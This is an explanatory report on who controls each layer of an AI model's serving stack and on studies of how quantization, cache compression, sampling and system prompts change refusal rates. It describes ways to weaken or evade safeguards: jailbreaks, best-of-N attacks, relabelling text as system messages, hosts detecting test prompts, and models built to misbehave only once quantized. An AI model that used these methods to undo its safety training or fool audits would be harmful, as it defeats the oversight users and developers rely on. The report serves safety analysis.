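# Who controls the inference stack? Trust boundaries between model developers and serving infrastructure

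## How a model is served and who controls each layer

An inference stack is everything that turns a request to an AI model into a reply: the software that receives the request, the program that runs the model, the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces) and the hardware. The two main parties are the developer, which trains the model, tests it and publishes claims about its safety, and the host, which runs the model to answer requests. OpenAI is both when someone uses ChatGPT. But the host can also be a cloud company, an independent provider or the user, who then puts the system together differently from the one the developer tested.

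A trust boundary is a point in the stack beyond which one party has to rely on another's conduct because it can neither check nor prevent what happens there. Such boundaries are hard to avoid because of how models compute. A model produces a reply by combining the numbers that encode the request with the numbers in its weights. This computation needs full access to the inputs, weights and outputs, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but as of 2025 they were too slow for large models. Some party in the stack therefore runs a machine that holds all three in readable form.

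### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user sends a question to gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025, through an independent host's website.

The question first reaches a gateway, which is software that receives requests and routes them to models, often holding the keys to several providers. The encryption on the user's connection normally ends here, so the gateway's operator sees plain text. The operator can log the conversation, add instructions, send it to a different model from the one the user named, or rewrite the answer. Milder changes are routine. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, documents that under its default settings a host can receive a request with parameters it does not support, and will ignore them. Some companies run a gateway themselves, using a program such as LiteLLM. In its guide *Amazon Bedrock Mantle*, the user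 gives LiteLLM their Amazon cloud credentials, which makes the gateway worth attacking.

The chat template comes next. It is the text pattern that turns a conversation into the single sequence of tokens (word fragments and special markers) that a model takes as input. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes harmony, the format used for these models. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends, and keywords label its author. OpenAI trained the models to rank those authors when their instructions conflict, with the system message first, followed by the application's builder, the user, the assistant and finally any tool. Whoever controls the template decides which label each piece of text gets. OpenAI warns that a host must use the format properly to get the models' best capabilities, for example by removing old reasoning from earlier turns. That warning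 is about capability, but the labels also determine which instructions take priority, so a host can give a stranger's text top authority by labeling it as a system message, without changing the model's weights.

The inference engine, a program such as vLLM, SGLang or llama.cpp, loads the weights and generates the reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary (201,088 of them for gpt-oss) and picks one. The engine's operator sets how the token is chosen, how long the reply can be and which tokens are forbidden. The operator can also attach hooks, which are pieces of code that read or change the model's internal values while it runs. A hook does not change the weight files, so someone who checked only those files would not detect it.

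The weights of gpt-oss-120b are a set of files totaling 60.8 GiB for 116.8 billion parameters. Whoever holds them in readable form can copy them, train them further, edit them or swap them for another model's. A common change is quantization, which means storing weights with fewer bits to save memory and cost. At 16 bits each, the gpt-oss-120b weights would fill about 234 gigabytes. OpenAI stores more than 90% of them at 4.25 bits, so the model fits on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI did its post-training, the late stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, with the weights in that format, so the quantized version is the one it tested. A host that quantizes another model, released at 16 bits, creates a new build (one runnable copy in a particular number format and file type) that the developer may never have tried.

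The engine runs on top of an operating system, the drivers that pass data to the GPU, and often a hypervisor, which divides one physical machine among several customers. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes an encrypted service from the AI developer, treats the infrastructure provider as able to read anything in the machine's memory unless special hardware prevents it. GPUs also have their own debugging features, such as memory dumps. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that even where staff cannot log in to a machine, a cloud company typically keeps a control plane, the administrative interface through which it can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure the machine.

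The reply returns through the same layers, so anyone who could alter the question can usually alter the reply too.

### Who holds which layer

People usually reach a model through one of five arrangements. The closed-model arrangement has two rows in the table because cloud platforms sell it in two forms that look alike to the buyer.

| Arrangement | Gateway and chat template | Inference engine | Weights | Drivers and hardware |
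|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, or a cloud company that rents it machines |
| Closed model on a cloud platform, cloud company as host | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company, under contract with the developer | Cloud company |
| Closed model on a cloud platform, developer as host | Cloud company for login and billing, developer for the rest | Developer | Developer | Cloud company or developer |
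| Open weights on an independent host | Host | Host | Host, from a public download | Host, or a company that rents it machines |
| Copy on the user's own or an isolated network | User | User | User, unless the developer keeps them encrypted | User |
| Reseller or router | Router, then whichever host it picks | The host it picks | The host it picks | The host it picks |

The cloud company that bills a customer for a model does not always run it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells Claude through two products. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS operates the stack and processes the prompts in Amazon Bedrock, while Anthropic does both in Claude Platform on AWS and leaves only login and billing to AWS. For customers who set up a workspace before September 18, 2026, Anthropic may run that second product outside AWS. InfoQ (2026) reported that on Azure,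 Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models and Anthropic runs Claude. Claude customers on Azure can choose between options that Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* labels "hosted on Azure" and "hosted on Anthropic", and Anthropic operates both.

When AWS hosts a model, it shuts out the developer. Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines that answer requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*. AWS also shuts out its own staff. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes Bedrock's newer inference engine, where nobody can log in to the machines remotely and software updates must be signed before they go live. This is good protection against a curious employee, but Amazon still controls the stack because it writes the software and presumably decides which updates get signed. To know that Bedrock runs Claude as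 Anthropic tested it, Anthropic has to trust AWS or test from outside.

Contract terms can move a trust boundary even when the machines stay where they are. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the security analysts at Securosis noticed that Bedrock customers could use it only if they agreed to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic for 30 days. Bedrock's selling point had been that model developers never saw customer data. The two companies' pages also disagreed about where the data would be stored. AWS has since changed the terms. Under its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, its reviewers may look at what a classifier flags, and nothing goes to Anthropic.

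Once a developer releases a model's weights, it no longer controls how the model is served. OpenAI says it cannot add protections to gpt-oss after release or revoke anyone's access. A closed model on a customer's premises is a harder case, because the developer wants to hand over a working model and keep the weights secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose shipping the weights encrypted and releasing the key only to hardware that can prove what code it is running. Anthropic's litigation with the Pentagon centres on a closed model on an isolated military network.

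A router adds another party to the stack and can spread a user's requests across several hosts. OpenRouter rates each host on price, speed, time to the first token, rate limits, reliability and whether its tool calls come back well formed. It then picks a host at random for each request, favoring those with better ratings, though follow-ups in the same conversation tend to stay with the same host. None of these measures compares a host's answers with those from the developer's own build. Users can restrict their requests to particular number formats, but one of the options is "unknown". Each host also has its own policy on logging, retention and training, so two requests from the same user can fall under different rules.

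### Four things people call a safety guarantee

"Safety guarantee" can mean behaviour trained into the weights, safeguards around the model, test results for one configuration, or contractual limits on use. These differ greatly in how well they hold up when a model changes hands. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts technical safeguards by stage: training data curation, training, evaluation, deployment and post-deployment monitoring. Only data curation and training affect the weights that people download.

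Every host that downloads a model's weights also gets its trained behaviour. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse a wide range of requests, resist jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a refusal) and prioritise instructions according to who wrote them. These behaviours may not last, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists further training as one way to undo a model's safety training, and rates the safeguards on open-weight models as much easier to remove than those on closed ones.

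Someone who steals a model's weights does not get the safeguards that run around the model. These include the system prompt (standing instructions that the host puts before every conversation), monitoring, and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen inputs and outputs. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, show how much can depend on them. Anthropic gave Fable classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers) and pass them to a less capable model. At launch, this happened in under 5% of sessions. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards for Mythos, which only approved partners can use, and described it as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. In Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, Fable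 made no progress when the classifiers blocked flagged requests outright, though nobody in those tests tried to evade them. A thief who copied Fable's weights would have the model without any of these classifiers, making it at least as dangerous as Mythos.

Anthropic's later pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, follows the same pattern. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes differences in their benchmark scores to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene.

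Monitoring depends even more on who the host is, since some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets through. A host that deletes each request after answering it cannot see the pattern. A host behind a router probably can't see it either if the variations arrive as separate conversations and the router spreads them across several companies.

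*Covered Models*, Anthropic's policy page for its most capable models, states that the rules on retention and review "follow the model" to every cloud platform. The rules apply there by contract, so someone at each platform has to install and maintain the monitoring. AWS does this on Bedrock. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a further division of labour, in which the customer stores the records in its own cloud account, automated systems search them for signs of misuse, and the customer's staff handle any that are found.

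A test result measures one configuration of a model: a particular build, chat template, system prompt and set of classifiers. It may mean little once a host changes any of these. OpenAI titled its gpt-oss document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build the systems, and it told them they might need to add safeguards to match those in its own products. OpenAI also trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and its internal safety group concluded that even this version fell short of the company's threshold for "High" capability. Because this test already allows for a hostile host, its result holds up better under a change of host than a refusal rate (the share of harmful test requests that a model declines), which depends on the host's cooperation. However, someone with better training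 methods than OpenAI had in August 2025 might produce a more dangerous version.

Contractual limits on use bind people and companies, but nothing in a weight file enforces them. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence with a usage policy, so a host receives some terms with the download. However, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that use policies for open models are often missing or non-binding, and that the models' licences frequently conflict with restrictions that developers state elsewhere.

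### Confidentiality, integrity and the kind of host

Much of what hosts promise concerns confidentiality, meaning that nobody reads the weights or the data without permission. Integrity is a separate property, meaning that the promised model runs unaltered. A host can maintain one and violate the other. For example, quietly replacing a 16-bit build with a 4-bit one violates integrity but may leak nothing. If a host runs the advertised build but stores every prompt in a public folder, the developer's safety tests still apply, but users' data is exposed.

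The claims in a model card depend on integrity, and a promise that no employee can read a prompt does little to establish it. Trusted execution environments aim to provide both confidentiality and integrity. They are hardware-isolated areas whose memory the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. Cohere lists the substitution of different or tampered code among the threats its encrypted service should detect. The *Trust & Threat Model* from NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs that such services use, lists several threats that remain outside the protection: a malicious software image from the model's supplier, vulnerable inference code, an application that logs what users type, and physical attack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that if one party alone builds the program inside the protected area, the other parties cannot be sure what that program does.

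How much proof a user needs depends on the kind of host they are worried about. An honest but careless host intends to serve the promised model but makes a mistake, such as using an outdated chat template or an undocumented number format. Test questions with known answers have a fair chance of exposing the mistake, because the host treats the tester like any other customer. A dishonest host can save money by serving a smaller model, and can hide this by spotting the test questions and sending only those to the genuine model. Evidence against it has to come from something the host does not control. At a compromised host, an intruder has changed the gateway or the engine without the staff knowing, so the staff will mistakenly assure customers that the model is the right one.

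## Experiments on quantization and refusal

Quantization changes nearly every weight in a model by a small amount. Researchers can test fairly easily whether this affects safety by sending the same harmful requests to the original and quantized versions and comparing how many each refuses. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, with results ranging from no measurable change to a drop of 68 percentage points in the refusal rate.

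### Rounding to 4 bits

A 4-bit number has 16 possible values. To store weights in 4 bits, a program takes a small group of them, finds the smallest and largest, and spaces 16 values evenly across that range. It then rounds each weight to the nearest value. If the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45, the range is 0.75, and the 15 gaps between the values are each 0.05 wide. With a lowest value z = −0.30 and a step s = 0.05, the program stores each weight w as the whole number q = round((w − z) / s). The inference engine later recovers the rounded weight as s × q + z.

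| Original weight | (w − z) / s | Stored number | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 8.2 | 8 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.12 | 8.4 | 8 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.13 | 8.6 | 9 | 0.15 | +0.02 |

The first two weights are now identical, and the gap between the last two has grown from 0.01 to 0.05. No weight in this group can move by more than 0.025. Using 8 bits would allow 256 values and reduce that limit to about 0.0015.

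The program also has to store z and s for every group. At 16 bits each, they add half a bit per weight in a group of 64, so a "4-bit" build takes 4.5 bits per weight. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) measured the rounding error in two models with about 3 billion parameters each and found it was about 9% of the size of a typical weight matrix. The models stay nearly as capable as they were before quantization.

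Download pages for quantized models often list GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ. GGUF is the file type that llama.cpp reads. It comes in several precisions with names such as Q8_0, Q4_K_M and Q2_K, where the digit gives the rough number of bits per weight. AWQ and GPTQ are methods for choosing the rounded values, usually at 4 bits, and both start by running sample text through the model. AWQ uses the sample to find the input channels that matter most and rescales them to reduce the rounding error there, so two AWQ builds of the same model can have different weights if they were made with different sample text. GPTQ rounds the weights a few at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error so far. All these methods are designed to keep the model's behaviour close to the original on ordinary text, and none of them includes a test of refusal.

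### When quality holds and refusal falls

People who deploy quantized models often check that a build still answers well and assume that it is also as safe as before. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this assumption on 51 combinations of model and format. These cover six models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, each at several GGUF precisions, plus five AWQ builds and six GPTQ builds. Six of the 51 are baselines for the other 45. Each build answered about 735 prompts that measure quality, such as summaries and coding tasks, and 468 that measure safety.

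Kadadekar calls a row of results "hidden-danger" when the build's quality stays within 2 percentage points of the baseline, or improves, while its refusal of harmful requests falls by at least 10 points. The near-hidden-danger definition allows a quality loss of up to 5 points. Nine rows met the first definition and one more met the second.

| Model | Build | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
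|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B (near) | GGUF Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

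Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds are in the table. Both 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B are missing only because their quality collapsed along with their safety, and an ordinary quality check would catch that collapse. GGUF did much better at the same nominal precision. None of the six Q4_K_M builds was classed as hidden-danger, and their refusal rates, as scored by an AI judge, changed by at most 2.7 points. The dangerous GGUF builds were all at 2 or 3 bits.

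Some of the quality figures are odd. Llama-3.2-1B gained more than 8 points of BERTScore, a measure of how similar an answer is to a reference answer, after losing most of the information in its weights. The gain probably has more to do with how BERTScore works than with the model. This hardly weakens the argument, because deployment teams rely on such metrics. Kadadekar also paired every quality measure with every safety measure. In each of the 36 pairs, the two measures rose and fell together for some models and moved in opposite directions for others, so a rule learned on one model family could predict the wrong direction of change for another.

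Refusal is also hard to measure. For one build, Mistral-7B at Q4_K_M, matching keywords such as "I cannot" gave a refusal rate 65 points away from an AI judge's. The judge also found smaller maximum changes than the table shows, of 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. But the main result held up when Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 answers. It agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them, and none of the ten rows changed category. No human checked the labels, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain, but losses of 50 points or more are too large to be explained by labelling.

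Earlier interpretability research linked refusal to a single direction in a model's internal values, but checking that direction would not have caught these builds. It stayed almost the same as in the original model in every AWQ and GPTQ build that Kadadekar examined (a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means identical). The wording of the refusals was more useful, because dangerous builds tended to open their refusals in more varied ways. An index based on four such features flagged all ten rows and cleared 23 of the 45 builds. However, Kadadekar fitted the index to those same 45 builds, so its accuracy on new ones is unknown.

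### Why one changed answer proves little

A request that the original model refused and the quantized build answers is very weak evidence for judging the build. Such examples are easy to find. Each token depends on the ones before it, so if rounding changes a single early word, the rest of the reply can differ too.

Kaya measured how often this happens under mild rounding, using 8-bit builds of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B as controls. These builds predict ordinary text about as well as the originals. In a check on two of the models, rerunning the unchanged original gave identical text every time. The 8-bit builds, however, reproduced the original's reply exactly for only 8%, 35% and 7% of prompts, respectively, and the label switched between "harmful" and "not harmful" for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0%. Switches in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate of harmful replies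 changed by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, all of which could be due to chance.

Random sampling has a similar effect. Most services sample tokens with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. With sampling on, Kaya got different labels from two runs of the same unquantized weights for 15% of prompts on one model and 19% on another. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested 876 harmful prompts on four models with different random seeds and temperatures, and found that 14.3% of the prompts fell below the study's threshold for stable behaviour. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose label flipped between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.

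Counting only the refusals lost under compression can suggest that safety has worsened even when the total number of refusals has not fallen. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tests compression in which the host leaves the weights unchanged and rounds the intermediate values that the model caches for earlier tokens. The unmodified Mixtral-8x7B refused 120 of 320 harmful prompts. With a 4-bit cache, it answered 19 of those 120, and the paper treats this share, 15.8%, as the critical safety measure. Yet the compressed version refused 123 prompts in total, so it must also have refused about 22 prompts that the unmodified model had not.

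### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya's remedy is a paired test. Kaya gives both builds the same prompts and compares the number that only one build answered with the number that only the other answered. Kaya pre-registered the main tests by writing down the plan before collecting the data, but did so in a private repository rather than a public registry.

One test used 400 jailbreak prompts that had played no part in choosing the hypothesis. The published figures for Llama-3.2-3B imply this breakdown:

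| | 4-bit build complied | 4-bit build did not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Original complied | 126 | 54 |
| Original did not comply | 13 | 207 |

The original model complied with 180 of the 400 prompts (45.0%) and the 4-bit build with 139 (34.8%), a fall of 10.3 percentage points. Both complied with 126 prompts, only the original with 54, and only the 4-bit build with 13. The difference depends only on the 67 prompts where the builds disagreed. If quantization were equally likely to change an answer in either direction, those 67 should split about evenly, and a split as lopsided as 54 to 13 would occur about once in two million tries. On the same prompts, the 8-bit build's compliance differed from the original's by −1.3 points, which is within chance.

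The quantized model refused more jailbreaks than the one its developer released. Its refusal rate also rose by 5.7 points on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, but stayed about the same on plain harmless requests. The model seems to have become more sensitive to a request's style than to its harm. Kaya had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

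Qwen2.5-3B shifted in the opposite direction on a different test, which began each reply with a few words of compliance and measured whether the model continued or backed out. Across 562 harmful requests, an AI judge found that the original model continued into harmful content 18.0% of the time and the 4-bit version 24.2%. Kaya, the only human labeller, reviewed a sample of the replies, and those labels put the increase at 19.4 points, with a wide margin (6 to 33). Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift on either test.

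Rounding the weights made Qwen more compliant and Llama less. Any disturbance of that size may have these effects, regardless of the details of the rounding. To test this, Kaya built seven sets of fake rounding errors of exactly the same size as the real ones. Three shuffled the real errors within each group of weights, three used random noise, and one reversed the sign of every error, so that a weight that rounding had moved up by 0.02 moved down by 0.02 instead. Two further versions applied the real errors at half and double strength.

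| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, compliant start (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Average of six shuffled or random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Real error with its sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Real error at half strength | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real error at double strength | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The figures are changes in harmful compliance. The effects of random errors average out to almost zero, while the effect of the real error grows with its strength and seems to reverse when its sign is flipped. This is good evidence that the direction of each shift comes from the particular pattern of rounding in that build. It is not conclusive, because there were only six random draws, which for Llama ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, and the three shuffled versions alone averaged almost half of the real shift. Each build can reasonably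 be seen as a random draw. Most builds move refusal a little, some move it by several points, and whoever makes a build doesn't know how much it has moved refusal until they test it.

The half-strength version of Llama-3.2-3B predicted text almost exactly as well as the original, but its compliance had already fallen by 5.8 points. A quality check would have missed this rise in refusal, just as it would miss the fall in refusal in Kadadekar's hidden-danger rows.

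The effect also varied by quantization format. An AWQ build reproduced Qwen's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama's, and GGUF Q4_K_M produced no shift in either model. The number of bits doesn't explain these differences, because another build of Qwen2.5-3B with the same 5.0 bits per weight as Q4_K_M did become more compliant. MXFP4, the 4.25-bit format that OpenAI uses for gpt-oss, did not change Qwen2.5-3B's refusals but cut Llama's compliance with jailbreaks by 16 points. It also caused an unrelated fault in Qwen2.5-3B, which continued past the end of its turn and wrote a message from an imaginary user in 10.5% of replies to harmless prompts. However, these MXFP4 builds were converted from finished models, whereas OpenAI trained gpt-oss with the weights already in that format.

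### Where the audits agree and conflict

The results conflict most sharply on Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar found that the refusal rates of its AWQ and GPTQ builds fell by more than 20 points. Kaya's AWQ build of the same model complied with jailbreaks about as often as the original, and the GPTQ build complied 5.2 points less often. The two studies used different conversion software, prompts and judges. Kadadekar mostly made harmful requests directly, while Kaya disguised them. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and nobody has tested them separately. But if the outcome depends on the rounding error in a particular build, two builds with the same label can easily behave differently.

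A larger study is consistent with Kaya's findings on how common the damage is. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, collected about 322,000 responses from nine models in 161 configurations. With 4-bit AWQ quantization, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest of the nine to begin with, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Raising the temperature made the vulnerable models more erratic than quantization did, and the two effects did not generally compound. Prasad and Pal conclude that 4-bit builds can be reasonable for strongly aligned models. That works as a rough expectation, but Kadadekar's AWQ results for Mistral-7B and the Llama models show that it can fail badly in particular cases.

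*Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports that two quantization methods had opposite effects on the same model's refusals. On a test called SORRY-Bench, plain 4-bit rounding raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-4B fulfilled from 14.7% to 19.0%, while AWQ lowered it to 11.0%. Kaya independently found a similar rise of 3.8 points on the same test for a 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B. Plain 4-bit rounding affected deception more than refusal, raising the model's rate of deception on another test by 11 points, to 53.7%.

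In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) found no quantization method that was safest in every case. They wrote 1,067 difficult questions, had people rate the answers, and assessed 66 quantized variants of four models. At 4 bits, QUIK was the safest method for Llama-3.1-8B but the least safe for Mistral-7B, while AWQ was the safest for Mistral but showed weaknesses on Llama. Safety declined more at 2 bits, especially for Llama. Most of the other studies that tested models below 4 bits also found greater damage there.

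Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion in *Q-resafe*, reporting that every quantization method they tried made Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct less safe. For 4-bit AWQ, they also tested which sampling settings broke the model's refusals. Depending on the setting, attacks succeeded between 4.5 and 17.3 percentage points more often on the 4-bit Llama build than on the original. That increase is substantial, but much smaller than a comparison of the build's worst result (42.4%) with the original's result under ordinary settings (0.3%) would suggest.

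Chen and colleagues' 8-bit results are harder to reconcile with other work. Attack success rates were 3 to 16 points higher on the 8-bit AWQ build of Llama than on the original. Kaya found no significant shift in any 8-bit build after correcting for multiple tests, and results for Kadadekar's 8-bit GGUF builds changed by at most 2.6 points. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) also found that 8-bit quantization preserved safety, while 4-bit tended to reduce it. Chen and colleagues used an older model and deliberately hostile sampling settings, which may have exposed a weakness that the other tests missed. 8-bit quantization still looks like the safer choice for a host with enough memory.

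Some quantization methods also train the model while compressing it, and Chen and colleagues found the largest effects with these methods. A 4-bit Llama build made with one of them, AQLM, complied with 18.5% of harmful requests when the training used ten harmless examples and 77.4% when it used ten harmful ones. These results can't be attributed to quantization alone, since further training by itself can undo a model's safety training. Still, a host that downloads someone else's 4-bit build usually can't tell what text was used to make it.

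Refusal rates can depend more on the choice of model than on its precision. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports how often five models refused harmful medical requests at three precisions. At full precision, refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9% across the models, a wider gap than any that quantization caused. Relative figures can mislead when a model already refuses few requests. Meditron-7B, a medical model, lost 28% of its refusals at 4 bits, but its refusal rate fell only 2.9 percentage points, from 10.2% to 7.3%.

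### Repairing a quantized build

Chen and colleagues give the same prompts to the original model and its quantized version, then train the quantized version to prefer the original's answers over its own. They change only the weights that seem to matter most for safety. When they allowed 60% of the weights to change, the success rate of attacks on a 4-bit Llama-2 model fell from 42.2% to 1.8% after 1.2 hours on a GPU. When they allowed 20% to change, it fell only to 13.9%.

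A simpler repair, tested on AWQ, needs no training. It keeps the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. In one setting, attacks succeeded 29.8% of the time against the original model, 37.1% against the AWQ build and 30.6% against the repaired build. However, the method counts 60% of the weights as safety-critical by default. If this test used that default, the repaired build would average about 11 bits per weight and lose most of the memory saving.

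Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, also object that such mixed precision wastes the benefit of quantization. They build the repair into the rounding itself. Standard methods adjust the weights before rounding so that the quantized model's outputs stay close to the original's. Wee and colleagues add a second reference point, the raw pretrained model as it was before any safety training, and minimise

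L = D(safety-trained, quantized) − 0.75 × D(pretrained, quantized),

where D measures how far apart two models' probabilities for the next token are. The first term pulls the quantized model towards the safety-trained version. The second pushes it away from the pretrained one, and they compute it only over the 500 tokens on which the two reference models differ most, since that is where safety training presumably left its mark. The method needs no harmful examples, and for a 7B model it took about 26 minutes, against 22 for the method it builds on.

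They tested a demanding setup in which the model's intermediate values also have only 4 bits. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6 on SafetyBench at full precision, 57.5 with the best existing method and 60.1 with their repair, which recovered about half of the loss. For Qwen2-7B, the gain over the best existing method was only 0.3 points. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, and when Kharinaev and colleagues used it to test a copy of Llama whose refusals had been deliberately removed, the scores did not distinguish that copy from the original. A better score may reflect better knowledge of what is safe, but it is poor evidence that the build will refuse a harmful request.

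A third method uses quantization to restore safety that a model lost earlier. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) started with copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat that had lost much of their safety through further training. While converting them to 8 bits, they chose the rounding settings so that harmful requests would again produce internal values clearly different from those of harmless ones. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the task the copies had learned. The result shows that whoever controls the rounding can deliberately change a model's safety, though the method does not address harm from quantization itself. Quantization can also make a model less safe. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues showed that someone can prepare a model that appears harmless at full precision and misbehaves once quantized.

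### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones commercial hosts mainly sell. Kaya tested no models above 4 billion parameters. Kadadekar tested none above 7 billion and warns against applying the results to models of 13 or 70 billion.

The refusal data for larger models come from quantizing the KV cache rather than the weights. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters refused 63.4% of harmful prompts normally, 67.8% with a 4-bit cache and 50.0% with a 2-bit cache. Mixtral-8x7B, which has about 47 billion parameters in total, had a stable refusal rate with a 4-bit cache, but its rate fell from 37.5% to 6.6% with a 2-bit cache. These results suggest that size does not protect a model from extreme compression. They provide little evidence about the effect of the 4-bit weights that hosts commonly use.

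*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, which draws on more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints, reports that larger models lose less general quality at a given precision, although models trained on more text lose more. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, studied models from 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that different 3- and 4-bit methods tend to do badly on the same passages of text, with an average correlation of 0.82. Neither study measured refusal, and both Kadadekar and Kaya found that a build's quality is a poor guide to its refusals. A 70-billion-parameter model that writes as well at 4 bits as at 16 may therefore not refuse as reliably.

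A host that makes its own 4-bit build of a large model could check whether quantization changed the model's refusals by testing the build against the original. Kaya's study took about 108 hours on a single Apple computer with 16 GB of memory. For a large model, the main extra work would be running the 16-bit original on several hundred prompts. A customer who sees only the replies can't make this comparison directly, so auditors of hosted models have had to look for indirect signs of a quantized build.

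## Experiments on changing behaviour at run time without changing the weights

A host can rule out quantization by serving the developer's original weights and publishing the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so a match with the hash of the developer's file shows that the two files are identical. The customer still has to trust that the engine loaded the file the host hashed. Even if it did, the host can alter the model's replies through the system prompt, chat template, sampling settings, adapters and hooks, all without changing the weights.

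### Prompts, templates and sampling

Companies use system prompts to give a model a role, a tone and rules for a particular product. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models under eight kinds of system prompt while keeping the users' requests the same. Some prompts put direct answers first, for example, and others put refusing unsafe requests first. A model that refuses more harmful requests may have become better at recognising them, or it may simply refuse more of everything. To separate the two, Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated

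d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)],

where H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, F is the share of harmless ones it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model tells the two apart better, and a lower c means that it refuses more readily.

The prompts mainly changed c. It averaged 0.55 under prompts that favoured answering and 0.30 under prompts that favoured refusing, and it moved in the same direction for all 13 models. At the average d′ of about 2.4, a model would refuse roughly 74% of harmful requests and 4% of harmless ones under the first kind of prompt, and 82% and 7% under the second. None of the eight kinds of prompt was meant to disable refusal, so these figures describe ordinary customisation, and a hostile prompt could change refusal rates more.

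Some models are much more sensitive to the system prompt than others. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested five models on 36 protein-design questions under four system prompts. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Claude models, but by 27 to 87 points for models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon, mostly under a prompt that explicitly demanded caution. The Claude models' rates could vary less because those models refused every question about pathogens and toxins under all four prompts.

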